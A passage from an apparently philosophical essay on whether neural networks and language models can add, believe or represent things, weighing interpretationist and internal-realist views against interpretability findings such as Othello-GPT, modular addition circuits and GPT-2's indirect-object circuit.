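The calculation does not rule out a large collection of small tables. Each of the 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal can be stored as a square (6 bits), a direction (3 bits) and the number of trapped discs (3 bits). The full list takes about 12,400 bits, and the network has capacity for more than 7,000 copies of it. The A4 neuron's rule has three squares in its condition and three in its result, which takes about 36 bits, so the network would have room for 2.5 million such rules. A network doesn't store rules this neatly, but its capacity is large enough that size is no objection to the idea that Othello-GPT relies on many local rules.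 Researchers had to examine the network's internals to learn that it does use some.

For a small enough task, the calculation doesn't even rule out a complete table. Addition modulo 113 has 12,769 sums, and storing each answer takes about 7 bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with about 25,000 parameters could hold the whole table. Shieber's limit on storage doesn't rule out a table either, because it concerns how storage grows as a task gets longer, and this task has a fixed size.

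Millière and Buckner describe a more careful skeptic, who says that models interpolate, meaning that they handle new cases well only when those cases resemble their training examples. A model could do this without storing the examples word for word, so its limited capacity to store them doesn't refute the skeptic. Testing the claim requires cases that differ from the training data in ways that matter to the task.

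### Tables inside procedures

Even column addition uses a table. Adding any two ten-digit numbers purely by lookup would take 10²⁰ entries. A child who adds in columns needs only 200, one for each pair of digits with and without a carried 1. The child may have memorized every entry, but the procedure of working column by column makes those 200 enough for numbers of any length.

A system can therefore be more or less like a lookup table, depending on how many cases each stored item covers and how much processing the system does to combine the items.

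Block's machine would move along this scale if anyone tried to make it small enough to build. McDermott gives the example of a judge who says "My name is Pradeep" and later asks the machine to repeat the name. The original machine needs a separate set of stored conversations for every name the judge might give. Adding a single storage slot for the name reduces these to one set, but the smaller machine now keeps a piece of information and uses it later, which the original did not do. Block thought that enough tricks of this kind might make the machine possible without making it any smarter. McDermott replies that a few tricks would barely shrink a table this large, and that anyone who shrank it substantially would have to solve the hard problems of artificial intelligence.

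Block's example is at one extreme of the scale, where each stored reply serves only one conversation. If he is right about it, perfect behavior does not guarantee intelligence. But he does not say how much a system must compute to count as intelligent, so his argument does not settle whether a network that combines stored pieces to handle new cases is intelligent.

Anyone who suspects a network is "just a lookup table" has to say what its entries are and which inputs they cover. If the entries are complete addition problems, the network's right answers on those problems are no reason to expect right answers on others. If the entries are one-digit sums and the network carries reliably, finding those entries supports the claim that it can add. Othello-GPT falls between these cases, since each of its known local rules applies to a great many games but only to particular squares.

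## If behavior is what counts, can mechanism ever defeat an attribution?

Block's machine troubles people who think that inner workings matter to intelligence. Interpretationists hold that a system has a belief if attributing the belief is part of the best interpretation of its behavior. They still have a good reason to pay attention to what researchers find inside a network, because such findings help predict what the network will do in situations nobody has tested.

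### Dennett and Davidson

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, sets out two opposing views of belief. On one view, believing that there is milk in the fridge is like having a virus: it is an objective fact about what is inside a person, so brain science could in principle overrule any conclusion based on behavior. On the other view, it is more like having style or talent, and whether someone has the belief depends partly on who is judging. Dennett draws on both views, arguing that belief is objective but can be detected only by trying a certain strategy for predicting behavior and seeing whether it works.

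Dennett calls this strategy the intentional stance. To predict a chess computer's moves this way, you treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and expect it to act accordingly. You would expect it not to take your knight if it would then lose a rook. In the design stance, you instead assume that a thing will do what its designers intended, so you can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the physical stance, you predict from the laws of physics, as you would need to if the clock were filled with liquid helium.

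The intentional stance depends on rationality, because we can't use beliefs and desires to predict what a system will do unless it acts on them sensibly. Dennett starts by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the standard where necessary. A believer should have mostly true beliefs about things that matter to it and that it has had the chance to learn, and its beliefs should not contradict each other. A false belief needs a special explanation, which will itself mostly involve true beliefs. For example, a man might wrongly believe there is a snake on a barstool because he rightly believes he seems to see one.

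For Dennett, anything whose behavior this strategy predicts "reliably and voluminously" is a believer. He accepts that physics could in principle predict the same behavior. But Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes him arguing that a Martian who charted only physical paths could not explain an Earthling's successful predictions, because the Martian would miss a pattern that persists through countless physical variations.

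Donald Davidson reached a similar view by considering radical interpretation, the task of understanding a speaker from scratch. If a stranger says the same words whenever it rains, the words may mean that it is raining. They could also mean that it is sunny, if the stranger is always wrong about the weather. The interpreter must therefore work out the speaker's meanings and beliefs together. To do this, Davidson's interpreter relies on a principle of charity, which favors interpretations that make what the speaker says true (Cappelen and Dever 2025, *Going Whole Hog*). Davidson held that what a fully informed interpreter could learn about a speaker's meaning is "all there is to learn" (quoted in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini 2025, *AI Wellbeing*), and he held the same about belief.

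### Beliefs in language models

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply interpretationism to characters in a simulated town, each controlled by a program that combines a language model with a written record of memories and plans. One character started with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It met every resident, invited them and asked what activities they would like. It would be hard to explain what these conversations had in common without mentioning that goal.

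*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes that mental terms are legitimate only when they unify episodes that otherwise have little in common. This requirement would exclude thermostats, although Dennett's strategy also works on them. The party example meets the requirement, but it is a favorable case for interpretationism because researchers had written the goal into the character's description and the program used it in planning.

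Cappelen and Dever argue more broadly that everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT answers questions, justify attributing mental states to chatbots unless someone finds counterevidence. Answering a question is normally evidence of understanding it and knowing the answer, and these in turn are evidence of other mental states. They think people are good enough at recognizing minds to rely on such observations. This confidence seems too high because people's good record comes from judging humans, dogs and trees, not systems that learned to talk by predicting enormous amounts of human writing.

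Millière and Buckner place Cappelen and Dever's position close to interpretationism. But Cappelen and Dever treat behavior as strong evidence of a mind, whereas interpretationists hold that being interpretable in the right way is enough to have one.

They also argue that interpretability methods cannot identify mental states on their own. Suppose a neuron responds most strongly to images that look to us like a dog's snout. People supplied the label "snout", and the network may not represent snouts at all. Similarly, if neurons in the shape of Argentina lit up whenever you thought about Aristotle, you would not be thinking about Argentina. This is a good objection to labeling a neuron by its appearance or favorite images. It is weaker against the edits to Othello-GPT, where researchers used their labels for squares to correctly predict the network's moves on boards that no game could reach.

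Lederman and Mahowald make a different argument, which Goldstein and Levinstein summarize as the claim that some outputs of language models can be meaningful only if the models are genuine speakers. The rival view is that a model is like a library, and its words have meaning only because people gave them meaning. New names are hard to explain on this view. If a model invents a name for a historical figure and then tells that person's story, the name's meaning can't come from earlier use, because there is none. When people introduce a name, it refers to someone because they intend it to.

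David Chalmers gives interpretability a larger role. According to Millière and Buckner, he proposes looking inside models for "generalized propositional attitudes", states like human beliefs and desires but without the features peculiar to humans. Researchers could use these states to explain a model's behavior without first settling whether it has a mind like ours.

### Why the inside is still evidence

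An interpretationist can explain the relevance of mechanism as follows:

1. To attribute a belief or ability to a system is to say how it would behave in a wide range of circumstances, including many that will never arise.
2. Tests cover only some of those circumstances.
3. Findings about the system's mechanism are evidence of how it would behave in the others.
4. A finding about mechanism can therefore defeat the attribution, but only by giving us reason to expect behavior that would count against it.

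Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini support the first step. They say that under both interpretationism and the closely related view that beliefs are dispositions to act, what a system believes depends on what it would do in many possible circumstances, not only on what it has done.

But the circumstances can't include everything, since people who can add will fail to when they are asleep. Cappelen and Dever give the example of a hollow mask, which looks to most people like a face bulging outward. Human vision developed in a world where hollow faces are rare, so nobody concludes from this mistake that these people can't see. Cappelen and Dever suggest that language models may have their own normal conditions, set by their training.

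This is reasonable, but it could be used to excuse any failure. For example, the horse classifier's normal conditions could be said to include the photographer's copyright tag. It seems better to let the attribution determine which circumstances count. "It can recognize horses" covers photographs without the tag, whatever the classifier was trained on. If the failures follow a clear pattern, a narrower attribution may survive. Cappelen and Dever compare this to discovering that a safecracker can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones, a limit that bank robbers could still plan around.

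The "only" in the last step also needs qualifying. An attribution has to be part of the best interpretation, so a better explanation can defeat it even if nobody predicts a new failure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini report that Dennett accepts attributions of belief only when they explain a system better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact would.

ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, replied to people by applying simple rules to their words. Someone who knew the rules could predict its replies better than someone who took it for a sympathetic listener. Mechanism can defeat an attribution in this way, by giving better predictions, but this matters mainly for simple systems, because no description of a large language model's mechanism is nearly as easy to use.

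### Three tests of the argument

The horse classifier fits the argument. Its attribution map gave researchers reason to expect mistakes when they removed or added the photographer's tag, and the classifier made them. If it had not, an interpretationist could have continued to credit it with the ability and concluded that the map was wrong. The classifier lacked the broad ability to recognize horses even before the researchers edited the pictures, because it would have failed the same tests as soon as its training ended.

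Evidence about mechanism can also count against an attribution before anyone sees the network fail. If researchers found that a network relied on chest tubes to detect collapsed lungs, doctors would have good reason not to trust it with untreated patients, who don't yet have the tubes, even if it had not yet missed a case.

In modular addition, by contrast, researchers can check every sum, so there are no untested answers to predict from the mechanism. An interpretationist should therefore say that a network that gets every sum right can add, even if it uses a memorized table. Knowing the mechanism would still help predict the effects of damaging the network, since losing one table entry would spoil one sum and losing a circle could spoil many. But the claim that the network can add doesn't cover how it would perform when damaged.

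The same reasoning applies during training. While the general circuit was forming, the network still got most new sums wrong, so on this view it could not yet add, though the circuit was evidence that it soon would. Goldstein and Levinstein cite this network as evidence against the claim that language models merely memorize. It shows that a transformer can replace memorized answers with a general method, but it is weak evidence about what language models do, because it is tiny and was trained only on sums.

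Arithmetic in language models is harder to classify, because a bag of heuristics is an odd way to add but the answers are mostly right. An interpretationist would judge the attribution by which errors the method should lead us to expect, not by its oddness alone. Cappelen and Dever point out that someone who adds 3,477 and 2,508 and gets 5,975, which is ten too low, has made an ordinary mistake, whereas someone who says that 1 + 1 is 3 may not be able to add at all.

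The rules that Nikankin and colleagues found in the smaller Llama 3 model weaken the support for the claim that it can add numbers of any length. But only wrong answers to longer sums, or strong reason to expect them, would be evidence that the claim is false. The narrower claim that the model can add numbers up to 300 still stands.

Cappelen and Dever would go further and say that a system can follow a rule by using heuristics. They imagine a speaker whose brain contains the full rules of grammar but who normally talks by adapting remembered sentences. The brain occasionally checks these shortcuts against the rules and corrects them. Someone who scanned the brain during a conversation would find only the shortcuts, yet the speaker would be following the rules. Cappelen and Dever add that the rules could just as well be outside the speaker, in the practices of a community that corrects mistakes.

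By analogy, a language model might follow the rules of addition because the mostly correct sums in its training text shaped its heuristics. But outside correction is not enough, since people's labels also corrected the horse classifier during training. The heuristics must also agree reliably with the rules on examples other than the ones that shaped them, and whether they do is again a question about untested behavior.

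### Block's machine again

Block's machine is a problem for this argument because its stored replies are sensible in every possible conversation of the allotted length. Someone who knew its mechanism would therefore expect no failure within that time.

One response is to accept that the machine would be intelligent. Pelczar defends a similar view in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, arguing that a system can have a conscious, intelligent mind if its input-output architecture is comparable to a human brain's, whatever internal structure supports it. An interpretationist could add that our intuitions about lookup tables come from real tables, which fail on any question they don't list. Finding such a table inside a real chatbot would be excellent evidence that the chatbot will fail on unlisted questions.

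The storage limit that Dennett urged Block to accept would instead exclude the machine. Accepting that limit means accepting that internal structure matters to some extent, though the limit doesn't require any particular mechanism. It also makes Dennett's view a form of what Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, following William Child, call supplemented interpretationism, the view that being interpretable as a believer is enough to be one only if some further condition holds.

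Cappelen and Dever have an easier reply. If we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we can reasonably suspect him even though he might be innocent. Similarly, the possibility of a mindless machine that talks well does not cancel the evidence that language models understand us. An interpretationist cannot give this reply, because this reply treats behavior as mere evidence of something further. It also creates a difficulty for Cappelen and Dever, because if behavior is only evidence, then evidence from inside a system could in principle outweigh it without predicting any bad behavior. They do accept that explanations in terms of simpler processes can sometimes defeat attributions, as with Clever Hans and ELIZA.

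### The puppet from Mars

In 1983 the philosopher Christopher Peacocke described a human body that has no brain and is controlled by a computer on Mars. The computer stores a vast but finite list of what a typical person would do given any history and any present stimulation, so the body behaves exactly as a person would in every circumstance. Peacocke held that the body is only a marionette and has no beliefs or desires.

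The example combines a lookup table with remote control, which raise separate issues. Suppose the computer contains a working simulation of a brain instead of a lookup table, and controls only this body. It would then be much like a brain a long way from its body. Many people would attribute beliefs to the combined system, even if not to the body alone. Distance therefore does not seem to rule out a mind, and the lookup table raises the same issue as Block's machine.

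An interpretationist can therefore reply that Peacocke has interpreted the wrong system, because the behavior belongs to the body and computer together. This reply is plausible, but it makes mechanism matter in a second way. Watching the body would never reveal the computer, so the interpretationist needs to know what causes the behavior to tell which system the behavior belongs to.

Cappelen and Dever say that Clever Hans's trainer did the arithmetic in the horse's performances. Similarly, if a chatbot sends every sum to a calculator program and copies the result, the chatbot and calculator together can add, but the right answers are no evidence that the language model can add by itself. An observer could discover this from behavior by disconnecting the calculator, but would first have to know or guess that it was there.

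### Answers that change with the wording

Goldstein and Levinstein think instability may be the most serious threat to attributing beliefs and desires to language models. A small change in a prompt can greatly change what a model does, which makes it hard to see the model as pursuing one goal. Interpretationists can't dismiss this objection as one about mere mechanism, because it concerns behavior. Dennett allows for some irrationality, but if a model contradicted itself whenever a question was reworded, attributing beliefs to it would be of very little help in predicting what it does.

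Agents that write software provide some evidence of stability, since they divide a goal into parts, run tests and revise their plans when something fails. But Goldstein and Levinstein note that users set these agents' goals, that each session begins without memories of earlier ones, and that an agent's training and instructions can conflict. Some other agents do keep their memories, as the characters in the simulated town did from day to day.

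Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two replies to the instability objection. The first is that each conversation produces a separate agent. An agent playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, while one writing a poem may care only about the poem. This reply explains differences between tasks better than differences between wordings of the same question. If a model gives opposite answers in two short conversations, the reply treats it as two consistent believers instead of one inconsistent one, but neither lasts long enough for anyone to learn much about what it believes. It would also be unclear what people mean when they say that the model itself knows something.

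The second reply is that the model has a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it does not believe. Unless this account predicts what the model will say to whom, it can explain away any inconsistency, much as von Osten's supporters claimed that Hans gave wrong answers on purpose. If researchers looked inside the model and found that it represented the same answer in both conversations, and that this representation guided its behavior whenever it had no user to please, a stable belief would be more plausible than the model's words alone had suggested. If the represented answer also changed with the wording, the model would probably not be hiding a stable belief.

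## If mechanism counts, which mechanisms are good enough?

Internal realists hold that having a mental state requires the right kind of internal states, playing the right causal roles. They therefore have to say which kinds are right, and they can't just require a network to work like a brain. Most start from representation, because a system can hardly think about something unless some of its states represent it.

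### States that do their work because of what they indicate

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine a brilliant octopus that taps an underwater cable between two castaways. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in their messages, cuts the cable and answers both itself. Grzankowski thinks the octopus fails to understand English because the meaning of the signals isn't why it responds as it does.

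It is hard to see how a meaning could cause anything. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the example of a soprano whose high note shatters a glass. The word she sings means "love", but the glass would break no matter what the word meant.

Dretske's solution, as Grzankowski explains it, is about how a state gets its job:

1. An animal has an internal state that reliably occurs when there is fruit overhead, so the state indicates fruit.
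2. When the animal reaches up in that state, it gets fruit.
3. The reward strengthens the link, until the state regularly makes the animal reach.

Learning gave the state control of the arm because the state indicated fruit, so the state now represents fruit. Dretske calls the state the triggering cause of a particular arm movement. He calls the fact that the state indicated fruit the structuring cause, because it explains why the state moves the arm at all.

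A thermostat has a structuring cause too. An engineer wired its metal strip to the boiler because the strip's bending indicates temperature. But the thermostat gets its meaning from the engineer, whereas the animal acquired its own by learning. Grzankowski suggests that a network could likewise acquire its own meaning through training. Training rewarded Othello-GPT for predicting moves, and states that indicated who owned a disc helped it predict them.

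Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly Othello-GPT's weights. The copy would make the same predictions in the same way, but on this account, oddly, its states would represent nothing, because no learning had selected them. Nobody could tell the two networks apart by looking inside, so an internal realist who follows Dretske can't judge a network by its mechanism alone. They also need to know its history, which researchers usually do.

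### Maps that a system exploits

Nicholas Shea's account, which Millière and Buckner summarize, starts from the idea that a set of internal states can represent a domain if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things in that domain.

Mirroring alone is too easy to find to be a sufficient test. Ten books on a shelf have an order, and so do ten stations on a railway line, but the books are not a map of the line. If a passenger moved a bookmark one book along at every stop and got off when it reached the seventh, the passenger would be using the order of the books to navigate. Shea requires this kind of exploitation, in which the system's success depends on the correspondence.

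Millière and Buckner consider Othello-GPT perhaps the most compelling example, because editing its encoded board changes its moves to suit the new position. The edits are good evidence that the network uses its record of what is on each square, but weaker evidence that it uses the layout of the board. Beckmann and Queloz projected the squares' probe directions into two dimensions and found that neighboring squares lay next to each other, in rough rows and columns. But they caution that nobody has shown the network relies on this arrangement, and that Li and colleagues saw a weaker version of it even in probes trained on random transformations of the moves. By Shea's standard, the internal layout may be more like the books before the passenger starts using them.

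### Information, use and error

In 2023, Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a network represents something, along with ways to test them. The activations must carry information about the thing, the network must use that information for its task, and the activations must be able to misrepresent the thing.

Millière and Buckner explain the need for the last criterion with the example of a neural state in a frog that is caused by flies and occasionally by bees. If the state represents whatever causes it, it means "fly or bee" and is never wrong. Philosophers usually explain how such a state can be wrong by appealing to its function. The frog's state is supposed to respond to flies because natural selection preserved it for helping frogs catch them. In a network, training can serve the same role as natural selection.

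Subject-verb agreement shows how the tests fit together. A probe can check whether the activations carry the information that a subject is singular or plural, and erasing that information can show whether the model uses it. Testing for misrepresentation takes a further experiment:

1. Find a sentence with a singular subject for which the model wrongly predicts a plural verb.
2. Check whether the probe reads the subject as plural.
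3. If it does, shift the activations toward "singular" and leave the rest alone.
4. See whether the model now predicts the singular verb.

If it does, the model probably made the mistake because it had misrepresented the subject. If the probe had read "singular" all along, the mistake would have come from how the model used that information. In a similar test, strengthening the taxi model's signal for its true location made its turns legal again.

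*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises two objections to Harding's criteria. The first is that the criteria tie each representation to one task, which makes claims about representation less general and so less useful for explanation. The second is that the possibility of error need not be a criterion, because neither representation nor misrepresentation explains success or failure by itself. The first objection seems right, since a state that guides both verbs and pronouns should count as one representation of grammatical number. Even if the second is right, the error test is still useful in practice, because researchers need to know whether a failure came from wrong information or from failing to use the right information.

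What a state represents can matter even when it makes no difference to the output. Grzankowski imagines two mortgage-approval models that both reject every Hispanic applicant. The first relies on a bizarre, irrelevant property that happens to coincide perfectly with being Hispanic, and the second represents applicants' ethnicity and uses it. A bank should shut down both, but Grzankowski thinks only the second implements racism.

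Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet five conditions drawn from theories of representation. Four concern information, causal power, matching structure and a history of selection. The fifth requires that reasoning with the representations follow patterns familiar from everyday psychology. None requires a system to do its task by one general algorithm, so a bag of heuristics can still operate on genuine representations.

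### Two verdicts from one philosopher

Grzankowski uses these ideas to judge two networks. His argument about GPT-2 small, which prefers "Mary" after "John gave a bottle of milk to", runs roughly as follows:

1. One competent way to complete the sentence is to use the information that only John and Mary are under discussion, that John is the giver, and that people don't usually give things to themselves. There may be other competent ways.
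2. The model's circuit finds the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the other.
3. That is not one of the competent ways.
4. So these completions don't show competence with indirect objects.

He objects that the process looks more like mechanical pattern matching than thought. He does not count it against the model that people do the task differently.

Grzankowski argues that, if Li and colleagues are right, Othello-GPT has states that stand for the board and guide its predictions because they stand for the board. That would meet Dretske's standard, and Grzankowski calls it "a real spark of intelligence", though he does not claim that the network is an intelligent Othello player.

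Grzankowski's two verdicts contrast less than they appear to, because he judges GPT-2 small on linguistic competence and Othello-GPT on representation. GPT-2 small might well pass the test of representation too, since some of its heads indicate that a name has occurred before, and training presumably gave them their influence for that reason. Grzankowski mentions this possibility but sets it aside. He asks whether GPT-2 small uses the meaning of "give". If we asked in the same way whether Othello-GPT uses the capture rule, the answer would be mixed, because at least one of the rules it is known to use ignores who owns the discs.

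It also matters whether the standard was set before the mechanism was known. Dretske's theory dates from 1988, so nobody could have tailored it to Othello-GPT. Grzankowski's paper gives its standard for indirect objects only after describing the circuit, and it leaves the standard's details to linguists. Giving the standard afterward is risky because almost any process looks unintelligent once it is written out in three steps. Adding on a clock face by multiplying cosines, for example, might look unintelligent.

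A safer method is to say in advance what information the ability must depend on. Understanding "John gave a bottle of milk to" requires using information about who is giving. We can tell this from what the claim means, without knowing anything about GPT-2. The circuit fails this standard because no step in it uses that information. Grzankowski's verdict therefore still holds, but the simplicity of the process is not a good reason for it.

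### Good and bad mechanisms in one model

Beckmann and Queloz think of understanding as grasping connections, and they distinguish three tiers by what a model connects.

| Kind of understanding | What the model connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | Different appearances of the same thing | A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet for the Golden Gate Bridge, active for descriptions in several languages and for pictures |
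| State-of-the-world | Different things, through facts about them | Othello-GPT's record of the board, which it updates after every move |
| Principled | Many facts, through a rule behind them | The addition network that replaced memorized sums with a general method |

The bridge feature also affects what the model writes. When researchers set the feature to ten times its usual maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge.

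A single model can contain mechanisms from several tiers. Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of memorized text, crude shortcuts and general procedures, which run side by side with little central control. They cite research that found a circuit for processing the logical form of arguments. Other mechanisms, which respond to an argument's content, can override it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument with absurd premises. Finding a good mechanism is therefore not enough, because the model may not act on it. Leela likewise found winning chess moves in its middle layers but then played other moves.

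They also cite Merullo and colleagues, who separated weights that matter for many inputs from weights that matter for only a few. Removing the second kind suppressed word-for-word recitation and factual recall but largely preserved logical reasoning. This suggests that the mixture has real parts that researchers can partly separate.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* reaches a similar picture from a more formal definition. A system understands a property of something if four conditions hold:

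- It contains an adequate model of the thing.
- The model tracks the property without memorizing cases.
- Stable links connect the model to the thing.
- The system can use the model to work out the property.

To check for memorization, a tester changes details that shouldn't matter and sees whether the answers stay right. On this account, understanding comes in degrees. The paper's hypothesis is that networks usually have "fractured understanding", made of many locally reliable pieces without a small set of principles to unite them.

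If a network works this way, success in one range of cases is weak evidence of success in another, so a tester needs many more examples to support the same claim.

The definition allows a lot to count as part of the system. One of the paper's examples is a small network that learned a mathematical function whose zero points form a doughnut-shaped surface. The learned surface had exactly one hole, although the network's training included no explicit mention of holes. But separate programs extracted the surface and counted its holes. The paper treats the extraction program as part of the system in one place and as the investigator's tool in another. If it is only a tool, the network contains the information about the hole, but the investigator works out the answer.

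### People use shortcuts too

If being able to add required using one general algorithm, many people would fail too. An adult who adds 36 and 59 may compute 36 + 60 − 1. The same adult probably knows 6 + 9 by heart, and can reject 195 as far too big or 94 because an even number plus an odd one must be odd. We still say that this adult can add, and this mixture of recall, rearrangement and estimation has a lot in common with Claude 3.5 Haiku's parallel paths and the rules in Llama 3.

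Catching a ball is a more surprising case. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* suggests that a physicist who catches one has an unspoken mental model of its path. There is a simpler possibility, which psychologists have discussed for decades. Ignore air resistance, and suppose the ball is in the air for a time T, moves horizontally at speed v, and will land exactly where the fielder is standing. After time t its height is ½gt(T − t), where g is the strength of gravity, and its horizontal distance from the fielder is v(T − t). The slope of the fielder's line of sight is the height divided by the distance:

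½gt(T − t) / v(T − t) = gt/2v.

The slope rises at a constant rate. If the rise speeds up, the ball will land behind the fielder, and if it slows down, in front. A fielder can therefore reach the right place by running so that the slope keeps rising steadily, without predicting where the ball will land.

According to the paper, the physicist's unspoken model should fail on the Moon, where gravity is weaker. The rule would still work there, because it holds for any value of g, which the fielder doesn't need to know. So a shortcut can work in a wider range of conditions than a more elaborate model. Fielders who use the rule can catch, but their catches would be poor evidence that they understand trajectories.

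Skilled thinking also relies on shortcuts. Chess grandmasters depend heavily on recognizing patterns, and they typically think only a few moves ahead in the middle of a game. Psychologists have found that people accept invalid arguments more readily when the conclusion is believable. Millière and Buckner report that Lampinen and colleagues found the same bias in language models.

### What would disqualify a network?

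Beckmann and Queloz accept that people use heuristics but argue that they can override them and look for simpler principles that cover more cases.

**Range of success.** The heuristics should work across the cases the attribution covers. A model whose rules work only for small numbers doesn't count as able to add in general unless it has another method for larger ones.

**Response to error.** A competent person who gets a sum wrong can often notice and correct the mistake. Some networks also recover from errors. When researchers stopped forcing a bad plan on the Sokoban network, it usually formed a better one, and Othello-GPT's later layers restored a disc's color after a single edit. The chess networks that made illegal moves had no chance to reconsider, so we can infer little from those moves about whether the networks could have corrected them.

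**An exact method to fall back on.** People who estimate a sum in their heads can calculate it exactly on paper, and some models can write out their working or run a program. But a model that has an exact method may not use it when it needs to. A model that confidently guesses at ten-digit sums would be less competent than one that uses a calculator.

These checks are mostly about behavior, and an interpretationist could accept all three. An internal realist should add a fourth, which is whether the heuristics use facts about the subject matter. "Ends in 6" and "is near 60" are facts about the numbers, and the slope of the line of sight is a fact about the ball. But a photographer's tag is not a fact about the horse, and the number of times a name occurs is not a fact about who gave the milk. A system whose heuristics use facts about the subject matter can have a genuine but limited ability.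 If its heuristics use something else, it lacks that ability however often it gives the right answer, unless another mechanism supplies it.

The distinction is sometimes hard to draw. For example, a patient's age is relevant to whether they have COVID-19, but not to whether an X-ray shows it. As with GPT-2 small, the remedy is to define the ability being attributed to the network before looking inside it.

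### Could brain science show that people can't think?

If abilities depend on mechanism, everyday judgments about what people can do seem to depend on discoveries nobody has made yet. But people knew their neighbors could add long before anyone studied neurons, and it would be absurd to withdraw that judgment if brain scans showed that the neighbors add using a bag of heuristics.

One reply is that people set the standard. Grzankowski says that when we test a child, we assume that some process in the adult brain is uncontroversially cognitive. An internal realist could extend this by saying that "adding" refers to whatever process adults use, so no discovery could show that adults don't add. But then a network would count as adding only if its process resembled ours, and Grzankowski himself allows for intelligence quite unlike ours.

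A better reply is that the standard is low enough that we know people meet it. It requires states that carry relevant information and guide behavior, and we have plenty of evidence for these without a brain scan. Someone who misreads a 6 as an 8 when adding gives a sum that is two too high, and gets it right once we point out the mistake. That pattern is hard to explain unless the person was using information about the digits. Shieber's calculation also rules out the possibility that a friend who can talk for an hour is a table of stored conversations.

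The internal realist can then admit that some discoveries would matter, since many people would stop attributing beliefs to a neighbor whose body turned out to be Peacocke's puppet, controlled by a computer on Mars that looks up every movement. That remote possibility is no reason to doubt what we know about actual neighbors, just as people could identify water before chemists knew what it was made of.

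These replies would not help an internal realist who demanded one exact algorithm for each ability. If we applied that standard to people, a brain scan could easily show that most of them can't do mental arithmetic, which is a good reason to reject it for networks too.
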